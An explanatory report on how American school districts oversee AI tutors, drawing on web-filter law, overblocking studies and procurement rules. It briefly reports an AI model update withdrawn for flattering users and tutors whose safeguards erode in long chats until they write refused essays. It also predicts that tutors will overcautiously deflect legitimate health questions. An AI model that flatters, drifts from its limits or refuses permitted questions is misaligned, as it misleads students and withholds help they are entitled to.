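# How School Districts Oversee the AI Systems Children Use

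## How software reaches children in American school districts

A school district is the local public body that runs a set of public schools in the United States. Districts hire teachers, set budgets, and choose textbooks and software. The software includes web filters, gradebooks, reading games and, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, chatbots. It comes from vendors, which are companies that supply schools with programs or devices, either free or for payment. Some newer products are student-facing AI, which is generative AI that a child uses directly. An AI tutor is student-facing AI that teaches, sets practice or gives feedback through conversation. No federal agency approves AI tutors before children use them, so the decision falls mostly to districts, which differ greatly in the staff and money they can devote to it.

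### The districts and their size

Voters elect the board in most districts, though a small number have appointed members, according to Ballotpedia's *School district*. The federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) counted 13,303 regular districts in operation in 2023–24, plus 4,212 independent charter agencies, which contain only charter schools (*Operational and student membership status of public elementary and secondary schools*). Counting agencies of every type, Texas has 1,232 and Hawaii has one (NCES, *Number of operating public elementary and secondary schools and districts*). Public schools enrolled 49.3 million students in 2024–25, according to federal data reported by the trade news site K-12 Dive.

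Enrolment varies widely between districts. In 2019–20, the most recent year in NCES's *Number and percentage distribution of regular public school districts and students* (2021), 288 districts had 25,000 students or more. They made up 2.2% of districts and taught 35.7% of students. Another 6,204 districts, 47% of those with a known size, had fewer than 1,000 students each and together taught between 5 and 6% of students. The table gives no median, but its counts put the median district a little above 1,000 students, while the mean is about 3,600. Most students attend a district of 10,000 or more, so a statistic about "most districts" can describe a small share of children. New York City had 845,509 students in 2023–24, according to Ballotpedia's *Largest school districts in the United States by enrollment* (2025), and one decision there covers more children than decisions in thousands of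 small districts combined.

Small districts have few administrative staff. Sara May White found that three-quarters of districts serving rural areas enrol fewer than 1,990 students and that some employ a single administrator. That person reviews vendors' privacy policies in addition to other duties, such as running the buses.

### Who decides what

The school board adopts policy, passes the budget and votes on large contracts. It hires a superintendent, who turns the policy into procedures and manages the staff. Technology staff run the network, the student accounts and the filter. They usually also keep the list of approved software, so in practice they decide what students can open on a school laptop. Principals control a modest school budget and enforce the rules in their buildings. Teachers choose what to use in each lesson and decide what help students may use on an assignment. The division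 of these responsibilities varies a good deal between districts.

Districts have divided decisions about AI differently among boards, administrators and teachers. *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), a survey of large districts' policies, reports that the board of Miami-Dade County, Florida, told its superintendent in August 2025 to write AI guidance, including a tiered framework for classroom tasks. A year later the guidance did not appear to be public, though the district had since arranged with Google to offer its Gemini chatbot to high school students. In summer 2026, the board in Orange County, Florida, passed a policy that lets students use AI for research but forbids them to hand in graded work that AI produced. It left classroom guidelines to teachers. Chicago keeps a central list of approved technology that includes some AI tools but not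 ChatGPT or Claude. Houston lets students under 14 use approved tools only in class assignments with a staff member supervising; older students need a parent's consent and the teacher's permission.

Erin Mote (2026), who heads the education non-profit InnovateEDU, told a Senate subcommittee that 79% of districts report having formal AI guidelines, up from 57% a year earlier. She cited the Consortium for School Networking, an association of school technology leaders. Far fewer teachers seem to have received such guidelines. Mills Rodrigo cites a 2026 Gallup poll in which 18% of teachers said administrators had given them any formal guidance on using AI tools.

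### Three routes into the classroom

The most visible route is the bid contract. For purchases above a dollar threshold, a district generally has to follow public bidding rules. It describes what it wants, vendors submit offers, staff score them, and the board votes on the winner. The process is slow, but it puts the vendor's promises in writing and includes at least one public meeting where parents can object.

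Small purchases skip most of the district's purchasing process. A principal who wants a writing program for two classrooms can often buy it from the school's own budget, at a price too low to require bidding. The district office may learn of the program only when a teacher asks for help logging in. Whether anyone examines the privacy terms depends on whether the district requires a review for every product or only for expensive ones.

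Software can also arrive without any purchase. A teacher signs up for a free account, accepts the vendor's standard terms with a click and gives the class a link. Or a vendor adds a feature to a product the district already uses. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* points out, for example, that Google's Gemini can appear when students search on school Chromebooks. Such a change could reach many students. The Century Foundation's *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* cites a New York Times survey in which roughly 80% of teachers worked in districts that use Chromebooks. District administrators can often turn such features off, but someone has to notice them first.

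Mote argues that generative AI came to schools mainly in this last way. She calls it an "arrival technology", one that students and teachers brought in through their own habits before any pilot or risk review could begin. Her testimony also cites a count by the education software company Instructure, which found that districts used an average of 2,982 distinct digital tools in the 2024–25 school year and that a single student used 48. An official who reviewed one tool every working day would need about twelve years to review them all, and most of the products would have changed by then. The count includes everything people opened, even trivial sites, so a sensible district would not review all of it, but no board has voted on more than a small fraction of what its students use.

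### What FERPA and COPPA require

Two federal privacy laws apply whichever route a product takes. The older, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), binds schools and districts that receive money from the federal Department of Education. Parents may inspect their child's education records and ask for corrections, and the school needs their written consent before it discloses identifiable information from those records, unless an exception applies. These rights pass to the student at 18. Districts usually share records with software vendors under the "school official" exception, which does not require parents' consent. It applies if the company does work that employees would otherwise do, the district keeps direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records, and the company does not pass them on without authorization. The main penalty for violating FERPA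 is the loss of federal funds, which would hurt the district more than the vendor. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that families cannot sue under the law. FERPA covers only records and sets no standard for what a program may tell a child.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies to companies that run commercial websites, apps or online services, if the service targets children under 13 or the company knows it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. The company must explain what it collects, get verifiable consent from a parent first, let the parent see and delete the data, and keep the data secure. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law and can seek fines. Under the Commission's long-standing guidance, a school may consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for the school's educational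 purpose and not for its own commercial purposes. Amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026 require separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data to third parties for purposes that are not integral to the service, which the Commission says include training AI. COPPA does not protect children once they turn 13, so most middle and high school students rely on FERPA, state law and the terms of the contract.

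How a product reaches children affects how well these laws work. FERPA's exception depends on the district's control over the vendor, which districts ordinarily get by negotiating a contract. When a teacher accepts a vendor's standard terms, the district rarely gets much control. Mote told the senators that tools built for schools operate under contracts that ensure compliance, while consumer platforms put children under broad public terms that allow companies to train models on their data. She overstates what contracts do, since they oblige vendors to comply but don't guarantee that they will, but she is right that without a contract the district has little to enforce.

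### The parts of oversight

When a middle school wants an AI tutor for seventh-grade maths, oversight begins with a mandate, a law or board policy that requires the district to control what students see online. The best known is the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA), which ties federal internet subsidies to web filtering. The district then chooses a vendor, agrees on a price, and signs a contract that sets out what the vendor may do with student data and who pays if something goes wrong. Many districts also run software that scans what students type on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of danger.

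Testing means asking the tutor the questions a confused, bored or distressed 12-year-old might ask and checking its answers. Approval is the decision to let students use it, perhaps only in certain grades or with a parent's consent. Once the tutor is in use, the district needs a way to detect failures, such as a way for teachers' complaints to reach someone who can act on them. The last step is withdrawal, when the district blocks a tool it had allowed or a whole class of tools, as New York City and Los Angeles both did with AI in 2026.

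Few districts go through these parts in order. Students often use free products before the district approves them, if it ever does. Testing tends to be the part districts do least, and existing research offers them little help. K-12 Dive reported that Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, which studies school policy, went through more than 1,100 papers on AI in schools and found 20 that evaluated its effects on students or teachers. The initiative's *AI is in nearly every classroom* describes districts as buying products for millions of students with almost no way to find out whether the products work.

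### How an AI tutor differs from a textbook or a website

School staff have long checked materials by looking at them. A textbook committee reads the same pages that children will later read. A web filter can categorize a page by its address because the page usually exists before a child requests it. Even adaptive math software, which chooses the next problem based on the last answer, has traditionally drawn on a bank of human-written problems that a reviewer with enough time could read in full.

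An AI tutor uses a language model to write each reply on the spot, one fragment at a time. Each fragment depends on the whole conversation so far and usually on a random draw, so two children who type the same question can get different explanations, one of them wrong. A reviewer can check only a small sample of what the tutor might say. If a student could plausibly answer in five ways at each of ten turns, there are 5<sup>10</sup> possible conversations, nearly ten million, even without counting the randomness in the tutor's replies.

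The tutor can also change after the district has approved it. It runs on the vendor's servers, often on a model that the vendor rents from another company, and either company can alter its part at any time without the school installing anything. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. A new model can change a tutor's answers in every subject, whereas an edit to a web page affects only that page. A district may therefore learn little from an August test about the product its students use in November.

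Some faults appear only deep in a conversation. The model works from everything the student has typed, so over a long exchange it can stop following the vendor's instructions. A tutor that declines to write an essay at the first request may write it at the fifteenth, and a homework session can turn into a talk about a child's unhappiness. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A technology director who tries ten questions in ten new chats will miss these faults. To find them, someone has to hold long conversations the way a child would, or read the ones children have had.

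### How many students use AI

Surveys show that student use of AI is widespread and growing, but their estimates differ. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 54% of American teenagers surveyed in autumn 2025 said they had used chatbots for schoolwork. One in ten teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some and 23% a little, according to the California School Boards Association's summary, *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*. Schwartz and Diliberti's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (2026), a report for the research institute RAND, found that the share of students using AI for homework rose between May and December 2025 from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 63% in high school, according to K-12 Dive.

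The highest recent figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026, in which 70% said they used AI for schoolwork. Part of the gap with Pew is probably real growth over the winter. Another part is due to Common Sense Media asking about any AI website or app, including writing assistants such as Grammarly, while Pew asked about chatbots. Common Sense Media rates media and technology for families, and its *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) discloses that makers of some products it evaluates help fund the institute behind the survey. Mote told the Senate that 86% of students were using generative AI in their schoolwork, but the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools...*, which announced the survey behind that figure, gives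 86% as the share who had used AI for any purpose in 2024–25 and 50% as the share who had used it for school-related purposes.

Whether schools permit AI is harder to measure. Education Week (2026) reported a Gallup survey from early 2026 in which 65% of school students said their schools allowed AI for assignments, and 49% said they could use AI tools on school computers, up from 36% a year before. Yet in RAND's December survey, fewer than one student in ten said their school permitted AI for homework. That difference is too large to have arisen in three months. More likely, RAND's students were answering about a schoolwide rule, which only about a third of them said existed, while Gallup's could count a single teacher's permission.

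Most of this use involves products that no district chose for teaching. Among the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey who used AI for schoolwork, 68% used general tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini and 14% used AI tutors, or about one in ten of all teenagers surveyed. Some of the general tools come through school accounts, as in Miami-Dade, but many do not. Of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those, about a quarter of the group, then opened it on their own phone or laptop.

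## The web-filter law and how school filters performed

American school districts have worked under one national rule about online content, the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), since Congress passed it in December 2000. The law set a narrow federal aim, let districts choose how to meet it, and allowed them to certify their own compliance. A mandate for AI tutors could easily take the same form, and researchers, auditors and journalists have measured some of what districts did under CIPA.

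### The law, step by step

CIPA is tied to E-Rate, a federal programme that discounts internet service and network equipment for schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees E-Rate, and a non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), runs it with money from a fee on telecommunications companies. The discount on internet access ranges from 20% to 90%, and schools in poor areas get the largest discounts, according to USAC's *Audit Briefing Book* (2020). A district that takes no discount on internet access or network equipment doesn't have to comply with CIPA, but about 83,700 schools were already in the programme the year before CIPA passed.

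The district first writes an internet safety policy. Section 254 of *Title 47* of the U.S. Code requires the policy to address five matters: children's access to inappropriate material, their safety in email and chat rooms, hacking and other unlawful activity, the disclosure of their personal information, and measures that restrict their access to harmful material. The district must give public notice and hold at least one hearing or meeting on the proposed policy. One meeting can satisfy this requirement permanently, because the FCC's *Report and Order* (2001), which set the rules for implementing CIPA, excused districts that had already held a suitable meeting from holding another.

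The district must also run a filter, which the statute calls a "technology protection measure". It must protect against images that are obscene, child pornography or, when the user is under 17, "harmful to minors". An image is harmful to minors if it appeals to a prurient interest, depicts sexual acts or genitals in a way that is patently offensive for children, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. CIPA does not require schools to block text, so the filtering requirement does not cover most of what an AI tutor produces. Staff may turn the filter off for an adult who has a lawful purpose. The district must pay for the filter without E-Rate discounts.

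CIPA also requires schools to monitor what children do online, but doesn't require them to track identifiable users. Many districts have since bought software that scans students' messages. A 2008 amendment added a requirement to teach students about cyberbullying and how to behave on social networks.

Each year the district certifies that it has done all this, and the government accepts this self-certification without inspecting anything first. In the FCC's original version, an official ticked one of three boxes on a form the district already had to file, to state that the district complied, that it was taking steps to comply by the following year, or that CIPA did not apply to it. The FCC estimated that reading and ticking the right box would take no more than one minute. Schools that buy through a consortium sign a separate form and give it to the consortium's leader, who does not have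 to verify it. USAC will not pay invoices without the certification, according to the FCC's (2025) description of its forms.

Under CIPA, a school that knowingly fails to certify gets no E-Rate discounts until it does. A school that certifies and then knowingly fails to run its computers as promised must repay the discounts for that period, and becomes eligible again once it fixes the problem. For most E-Rate errors at the time, USAC sought the money from the telephone or internet company, but CIPA makes the school repay it. The word "knowingly" weakens the threat a good deal, because a district that has never tested its filter does not know what the filter misses, and testing could only give the district knowledge it might have to act on.

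### Who decides what is inappropriate

Beyond those images, section 254(l)(2) of the U.S. Code leaves any "determination regarding what matter is inappropriate for minors" to the school board or another local authority. No federal agency may "establish criteria for making such determination", review the local decision, or consider the district's criteria when administering the discounts. The FCC may still ask to see a district's safety policy.

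CIPA sets a minimum for what districts must block but no maximum. A district risks its subsidy if it fails to block pornography, but the statute doesn't penalize it for blocking useful material, such as an encyclopedia.

In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld CIPA's filtering condition for public libraries by six votes to three, reversing a lower court that had struck it down under the First Amendment. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, reasoned that libraries have always chosen what to put on their shelves and that an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn the filter off. Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer agreed with the result and gave weight to how easily an adult could get the filter lifted. The case did not concern schools. PBS (2002) reported while the appeal was pending that nobody had challenged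 the school part of the law. The Court's reasoning also applies less well to schools, because CIPA gives most students, such as a 14-year-old at a school computer, no way to have the filter switched off.

### An enforcement system that relies on trust

The FCC had four months to write CIPA's rules, and it turned down several proposals to measure how well filters worked. Some groups wanted districts to certify that their filters were effective. Others wanted districts to count how often students tried to open forbidden images, how often the filter stopped those attempts, and how often it blocked material that was plainly acceptable. Some also proposed that schools collect complaints from the public and post the name of their filter vendor near the computers. Representative Ernest Istook argued that such public notices would let parents help monitor compliance.

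The FCC replied that the statute required none of this and that it wanted to keep the burden on schools low. Its worry about the effectiveness standard was reasonable. Most commenters doubted that any filter could block every forbidden image, and they feared that an honest official who signed the form would be making a false statement. The FCC presumed that Congress did not mean to punish districts that acted in good faith. Its refusal to require the counts was harder to justify, because they would have exposed nobody to a penalty. Congress ordered one evaluation by a separate agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, but did not ask districts to keep measuring.

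The FCC expected districts to certify their compliance honestly for fear of losing discounts and angering parents. It predicted that it would "rarely, if ever, be called upon to look beyond that certification".

### What auditors check, and who has repaid

USAC audits a small sample of the schools and libraries that receive E-Rate money, using its own staff or outside accountants. USAC's *Audit Report Briefing Book* (2026) includes an audit of KIPP SoCal, a Los Angeles school network with more than 10,000 students. To check compliance with CIPA, the auditors examined documents, evaluated the internet safety policy, and learned how the schools communicated and administered it. The description of their work does not mention trying to open either forbidden or legitimate pages on a student's computer. The accounting firm KPMG described nearly identical steps in its 2019 audit of Kirk Academy,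 a private school in Mississippi. In an article on early enforcement, Funds For Learning, a firm that advises schools on E-Rate, quoted a programme spokesman as saying that neither staff nor auditors reviewed the precise solutions schools had adopted.

USAC's *Common Audit Findings* lists violations such as safety policies that omit some of the five required matters, schools that kept no record of a public meeting, and schools that certified compliance while their filter was not in use. CIPA's penalty seems to be meant for the last of these.

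Repayments are harder to trace, because USAC's published totals do not separate CIPA from other rules. The individual cases on record are small or ambiguous:

| Recipient | Failure | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Morris Catholic High School, New Jersey | Complied with CIPA about six weeks late | $526 |
| Queen of Peace High School, New Jersey | Complied about six months late | $1,036 |
| Kirk Academy, Mississippi | No proof of a public meeting | $0 |
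| San Joaquin Valley Library System, California | Incomplete policies; no proof of a meeting at one member library | $0 |
| Cheder Menachem | Incomplete policy; too little proof that a filter was running | Unclear: $26,659 across three findings |

According to Funds For Learning, the New Jersey cases became known only because USAC pursued the money through Verizon, the schools' provider, and Verizon appealed, arguing that it could not have known whether its customers had complied. The spokesman said USAC had caught other late schools but could not say how many. In the California case, described in USAC's *Audit Report Briefing Book* (2022), the auditors recommended recovering $122,490 from the library system because it had no properly signed contract with its internet provider. They did not recommend recovering anything for its failures under CIPA.

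The totals for all E-Rate rules set an upper bound. By August 2022, USAC had recovered $49.5 million, about 1.3% of the $3.9 billion in payments covered by its 1,553 audits, according to its *Semi-Annual Audit Recovery Report* (2022). Successful appeals had cancelled a further $109 million in claims. USAC audited an average of 102 recipients per funding year, and the programme had 20,445 recipients in 2006–07, so a typical district could expect an audit roughly once in 200 years. The real odds vary, since auditors favour recipients of large sums.

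The programme's largest statistical exercise, the FCC Office of Inspector General's *Initial Statistical Analysis of Data from the 2007/2008 Compliances Attestation Examinations* (2008), also does not report how many errors concerned the filters CIPA requires. Auditors studied a random sample of 260 recipients whose managers had signed a list of claims, including one that they were enforcing a filtering policy. The analysts estimated that 13.8% of E-Rate payments were improper, give or take 3.1 percentage points, and sorted the errors by cause, such as poor documentation or disregard of the rules. More recent audits have mostly found billing mistakes. Across six audits released in September 2025, all the findings that USAC's *Audit Briefing Book* (2026) classed as significant were about invoices.

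Audits also did not always lead recipients to correct their mistakes. Kelley Drye's *GAO Audit Finds USAC Audits Lacking in Controls*, a law firm's account of a report by Congress's audit office, notes that 36 of 64 recipients audited more than once in three years had the same problem again. A district with complete paperwork has had little reason to fear this oversight, even if its filter was weak.

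### How much filters block

A filter can overblock, stopping acceptable material, or underblock, letting through material it should stop. A district can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2002. To imitate the way a teenager searches, they ran 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography, which produced 3,987 results. They classified 2,467 of these as health information, 516 as pornography and the rest as neither, and added a list of 586 leading health sites for teenagers. They then tested six filters common in schools and libraries, plus one sold for home use, at two or three levels of strictness each.

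| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked | Health points lost per extra point of pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1.4% | 87% | – |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Strictest | 24% | 91% | 19 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Moving from the loosest setting to the moderate one blocked 3.6 percentage points more of the health sites and 3 points more of the pornography, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Moving from moderate to the strictest setting blocked another 19 points of the health sites and 1 point of the pornography. In the study's sample of search results, that second step would block about 470 more health sites and about five more pornographic ones. The 19-to-1 ratio is rough because Richardson and colleagues rounded their percentages. A true gain of nearly two points in pornography blocked would roughly halve the ratio, though the strictest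 setting would still be a poor tradeoff. Some products also had only two settings, so the averages may not cover the same products.

Filters also did worse on subjects that teenagers might most want to keep private. Even at the loosest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up for some searches related to sex or homosexuality, such as "condoms" or "gay". The choice of product made little difference. At that setting, the best filter blocked 0.6% of health sites and the worst blocked 2.3%, a much smaller gap than the one between the loosest and strictest settings. A district that carefully chose a better filter could therefore lose the benefit by making the setting too strict.

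In *See No Evil* (2002), the health foundation KFF, which sponsored the study, concluded that schools could block pornography without losing much health information if they avoided the strictest settings. The results support that conclusion, but they come from the web of 2002, and a laboratory test of settings cannot show which ones districts actually use.

### Records from 16 districts

The best recent evidence on how school filters performed comes from The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology. It asked 26 districts for records of what their filters had blocked. Sixteen districts in 11 states supplied them, and nearly all of the other ten said that doing so would compromise their cybersecurity. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) counted more than 1.9 billion blocks in one month.

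That total includes parts of pages, such as advertisements, that a student might never notice were missing, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The categories of blocked content, which thirteen districts supplied, are more useful. The most common were games and social media, along with advertisements, entertainment, audio and video, and search engines. Sites labelled as pornography or nudity were not among the ten most-blocked categories in any district, and they were in the top 20 only in Seattle and in Palm Beach County, Florida.

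Some of the blocked material was plainly educational. In two days, the filter in Fort Worth, Texas, blocked about 3,800 requests for education websites and 648 for news. Forsyth County, Georgia, blocks a relatively narrow set of categories, yet its filter stopped videos about Picasso's life, a physics lesson and children's songs about the seasons. The Rockwood district in Missouri blocked its middle schoolers from the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention to LGBTQ young people, but let students open the sites of groups that oppose LGBTQ rights.

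Part of the problem is how districts configure the filter. The vendor sorts websites into categories, and the district chooses which categories to block. Vendors treat the full contents of each category as a trade secret, so an administrator usually has to rely on the label and a short description, which can mislead. Securly, whose filter is used by more than 20,000 schools, has a category called "sexual content" that covers sexual health and LGBTQ advocacy and is not meant to include pornography. An administrator who blocked it to comply with CIPA would cut off health advice and still need to block another category to filter pornography. The Markup found that districts routinely add exceptions one site at a time, after a complaint.

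Ten of the 16 districts had no process for students to ask for a site to be unblocked. Three let students ask directly, and three took requests through teachers. Where a process exists, using it can take persistence. Cameron Samuels, a student in Katy, Texas, first ran into blocks on LGBTQ sites in ninth grade and challenged the whole category as a senior, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Administrators refused, and the school board overruled them on appeal, but only for high schools. A mother of two elementary pupils in the same district later used the same process to try to unblock the Trevor Project for younger children. She lost and took her complaint to the federal Department of Education.

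What a child can read also depends on the district. Manatee County, Florida, blocked its students from the local public library's catalogue, while Forsyth County has no filter category for LGBTQ material. More than a decade before the investigation, the ACLU won a court case against Missouri's Camdenton district for blocking sites that supported LGBTQ people while allowing sites that opposed them. In 2024, Rockwood, another Missouri district 150 miles away, was doing much the same. Its chief information officer told The Markup that he had not heard of the case.

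The reporters chose many of these 16 districts because the districts had made news by banning library books, so the records may exaggerate how much the average district blocks material about sex and gender. That bias matters less for the blocked physics lessons and search engines, which have little to do with politics.

### What teachers and students report

National surveys suggest that the problem extends beyond those districts. In a 2023 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, 57% of teachers said that filtering can make it harder for students to finish assignments. The figure was 62% in high-poverty schools, whose students are the least likely to have another way to get online, and 50% in lower-poverty schools. Nearly three-quarters of students also reported a problem.

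The Center released its next survey in January 2025. About 70% of both teachers and students said filters got in the way of schoolwork, according to The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows*. Nearly a third of the teachers said their schools blocked content related to LGBTQ people, and about half said their schools blocked information on sexual orientation and reproductive health. Three-quarters said students used workarounds to reach the unfiltered internet.

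These numbers measure how common the problem is but not how serious, since a teacher who lost one video link in a year could truthfully answer yes. The Center also campaigns against excessive filtering, which may influence what it asks. Still, the share of teachers reporting the problem rose from 57% to about 70%, with no sign that the problem is fading as filters mature.

Workarounds also limit what a filter can achieve. In *Adolescent Pornography Use and Dating Violence*, a study of mostly Black and Hispanic urban teenagers in a state that requires school filters, 10% reported having viewed pornography in a public high school. Some may have used their own phones, which a filter on the school network does not reach. Many students also use their own phones to get past blocks on AI tools.

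### Why districts block so much

The obvious explanation is that CIPA can penalize a district for letting pornography through but, as The Markup points out, not for filtering too much. Lawsuits can correct the worst cases, but they are slow and expensive, and they usually bind only one district.

The penalties cannot fully explain why districts block too much, though. USAC rarely recovers money under CIPA, and a district that knew this would be unlikely to block YouTube for fear of an audit. Parents probably matter more. A parent who finds that a child saw pornography at school will call the principal and perhaps the local newspaper, while a student who cannot open an article about *The Odyssey* will more likely use a phone than complain. The person who sets the filter therefore hears far more about pages it failed to block than about pages it blocked by mistake, and would even without a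 federal law.

Schools also block sites for reasons other than safety. Games and social media top the lists because teachers want students to pay attention, and CIPA does not require schools to block either. The FCC said in 2011 that a blanket ban on social media was inconsistent with the law. Almost all of the 16 districts blocked at least some social media sites entirely. In Rockwood, the message on a blocked page cites both CIPA and the district's own rules, so a student cannot tell which one caused the block. Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association called the law "a handy crutch" for censorship it does not justify.

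### The case for the filters

Districts can fairly say they did what Congress asked. In 2002, when the requirement was new, 73% of schools already had filters, according to PBS, and virtually all have them today. CIPA is only partly responsible, since some districts wanted filters before it passed, but few national rules for schools have achieved such full compliance with so little enforcement.

Filters have also improved, at least according to people who run them. Scott Hansen, the chief technology officer in Manatee County, has worked with school filters since before CIPA. He told The Markup that the early ones were all terrible, that the leading products now categorize websites well, and that few teachers ask him to unblock anything. He also explained that many of the sites in his district's records were blocked only for guests on the network. His account is hard to check. Without a count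 of wrongful blocks, even Hansen cannot tell whether teachers make few requests because the filter works or because they have given up asking.

The low share of pornography in the logs is also weak evidence against filters. If students know the school will block and record their attempts, most will not try, so a filter that deters them will log little.

Local control also did some of what its supporters hoped, letting communities settle filtering questions for themselves. The Katy board treated high school differently from elementary school, which a national rule might not have done. Forsyth County's technology chief said that his district stays out of filtering LGBTQ material because families there disagree about it. But a board can respond only to what it hears, and blocked homework pages rarely come up at board meetings.

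### What this predicts for AI tutors

Lawmakers could ask districts to keep AI tutors safe in the way CIPA asks them to filter the web, with a local policy, a safeguard the district chooses, and a yearly statement of compliance. Florida has already extended its internet safety policies to AI. If districts responded as they did to CIPA, nearly all of them would meet the paperwork requirements within a few years, because policies are easy to write, vendors would supply templates, and the form would take little time. There is early evidence for this prediction, since most districts already report having AI guidelines while few teachers say they have received any. The prediction would be wrong if, three years after such a mandate took effect, at least a fifth of the districts it covered had no policy.

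The settings would probably err toward blocking, because a district could end up on the evening news if a tutor discussed suicide badly with a 13-year-old, but would get a mild complaint at most if it refused to explain contraception for a health class. Judging by the *JAMA* figures, going beyond a moderate setting could remove a lot of legitimate help for each small gain in safety. Overblocking would also be harder to notice than it is with a web filter, which shows the student a padlock. An overcautious tutor just gives a vague answer or changes the subject.

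A web filter is meant to block things, but districts buy AI tutors for students to use, and a vendor whose tutor keeps refusing to answer may lose the renewal. Overblocking may therefore be milder in these tutors than in districts' treatment of general chatbots, which they can block outright at no cost. Researchers could test fairly easily whether tutors overblock. They could use student accounts to put the same few hundred legitimate questions on health, history and literature to the tutors in a random sample of districts. If the tutors helped with nearly all of them, including the questions about sex and drugs, the prediction that tutors will overblock would be wrong.

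Wide local variation is also likely, though less certain than it was for filters. Filter vendors let each district choose its own categories. If AI vendors offer similar controls, children in neighbouring districts will get different answers to the same question from the same product. If vendors instead fix most of the behaviour centrally, children everywhere will get much the same tutor, and a few companies will make the choices that matter. Near-identical answers across districts in the test above would be evidence against the prediction of variation and mean that local control had come to exist mostly in name.

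The firmest prediction is that hardly anyone will measure how well school AI systems perform. CIPA did not require districts to measure filter quality, the FCC declined to add that requirement, auditors looked at paperwork, and districts had no reason of their own to count wrongful blocks. An AI mandate that copied this design would probably get the same result. The prediction would be wrong if even one district in ten could state, from its own tests, how often its AI tutor refuses a reasonable question and how often it answers a dangerous one badly. The filter record would be a poor guide to the effects of a law that made districts publish both numbers, because CIPA had no such requirement.

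## How districts buy technology

A district has the most power over a vendor just before it signs a contract, when the vendor still wants the sale. How it can use that power depends on procurement, the rules and steps a public body follows to choose a supplier and sign a contract. State legislatures wrote most of these rules to get taxpayers a fair price and to stop officials from steering contracts to friends. The rules work best for purchases such as buses and roof repairs, which a buyer can specify in advance and inspect on delivery.

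### From a need to a signature

A purchase starts when someone in the district identifies a need, such as extra maths practice for middle schoolers. Staff then estimate the cost, which determines the procedure. The threshold for open bidding varies by state. Texas raised its threshold from $50,000 to $100,000 in 2025, and California's was $114,800 that year. Below the threshold, staff usually compare a few quotes, but they can make very small purchases without doing so.

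For a large software purchase, staff typically publish a request for proposals, which describes what the district wants and how it will score the offers. A committee of employees reads the offers, may watch a demonstration, and gives each vendor points for price, features and experience. Staff negotiate with the top scorer, the superintendent recommends the contract, and the board votes on it, often with many others at the same meeting.

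Some districts also restrict lobbying during the competition. The Los Angeles Unified School District's *Cone of Silence* rule bars vendors from contacting officials about a contract from the day the district announces a request until it publishes the recommended winner. The rule does not cover the earlier weeks, when officials decide what to ask for.

A district can skip its own competitive bidding by joining a contract that another district or a purchasing cooperative has already put out to bid. California law allows this for many goods, and small districts have good reason to do it, since a single administrator can't run a full competition for every product. The joining district gets the negotiated price and avoids months of work, but it also takes on any problems the original buyer missed by not checking.

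| Step | What staff usually check | What they usually do not check |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | Budget, required functions | Whether this type of product helps students learn |
| Scoring | Price, functions, references, legal forms | How the product behaves with children |
| Board vote | Total cost, whether staff followed the rules | The product itself |
| Small purchase | Price, available money | Behaviour, evidence and often privacy terms |
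| Shared contract | Price, whether the original bid was lawful | Whether the product suits their own students |

The rules allow districts to check more. The Texas Education Code requires districts to consider price, the vendor's reputation, quality, long-term cost and several other factors, plus any relevant factor that the district lists in its request. A Texas district could therefore give a third of the points to an AI tutor's answers to distressed children, but it could also lawfully give them none.

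### How much evidence buyers have

Evidence that a product helps students learn is scarce even for the products schools use most. Langreo (2023), in *The Most Popular Ed-Tech Products Don’t Meet Research Standards*, reported that only about a quarter of the 100 most-used products met the requirements of the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on school funding. The law sets four levels of evidence, and the highest requires a well-run experiment. Instructure (2023), the software company behind the count, described the lowest as requiring "a logic model demonstrating a rationale", which is a reasoned account of why a product ought to work. A vendor can write a logic model before any student has used the product, but most of the top 100 products apparently did not have even that published.

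The findings were similar three years later. Instructure's *2026 Evidence Report* (2026), produced with Mote's organisation, InnovateEDU, covers 150 widely used tools. According to the trade publication Government Technology, most lacked evidence that meets the federal standard, though products built for schools did much better than general consumer products. Instructure counted only public studies verified by recognized outside reviewers, so a product without one may still work. The company benefits when districts worry about evidence, because it sells software for evaluating classroom technology.

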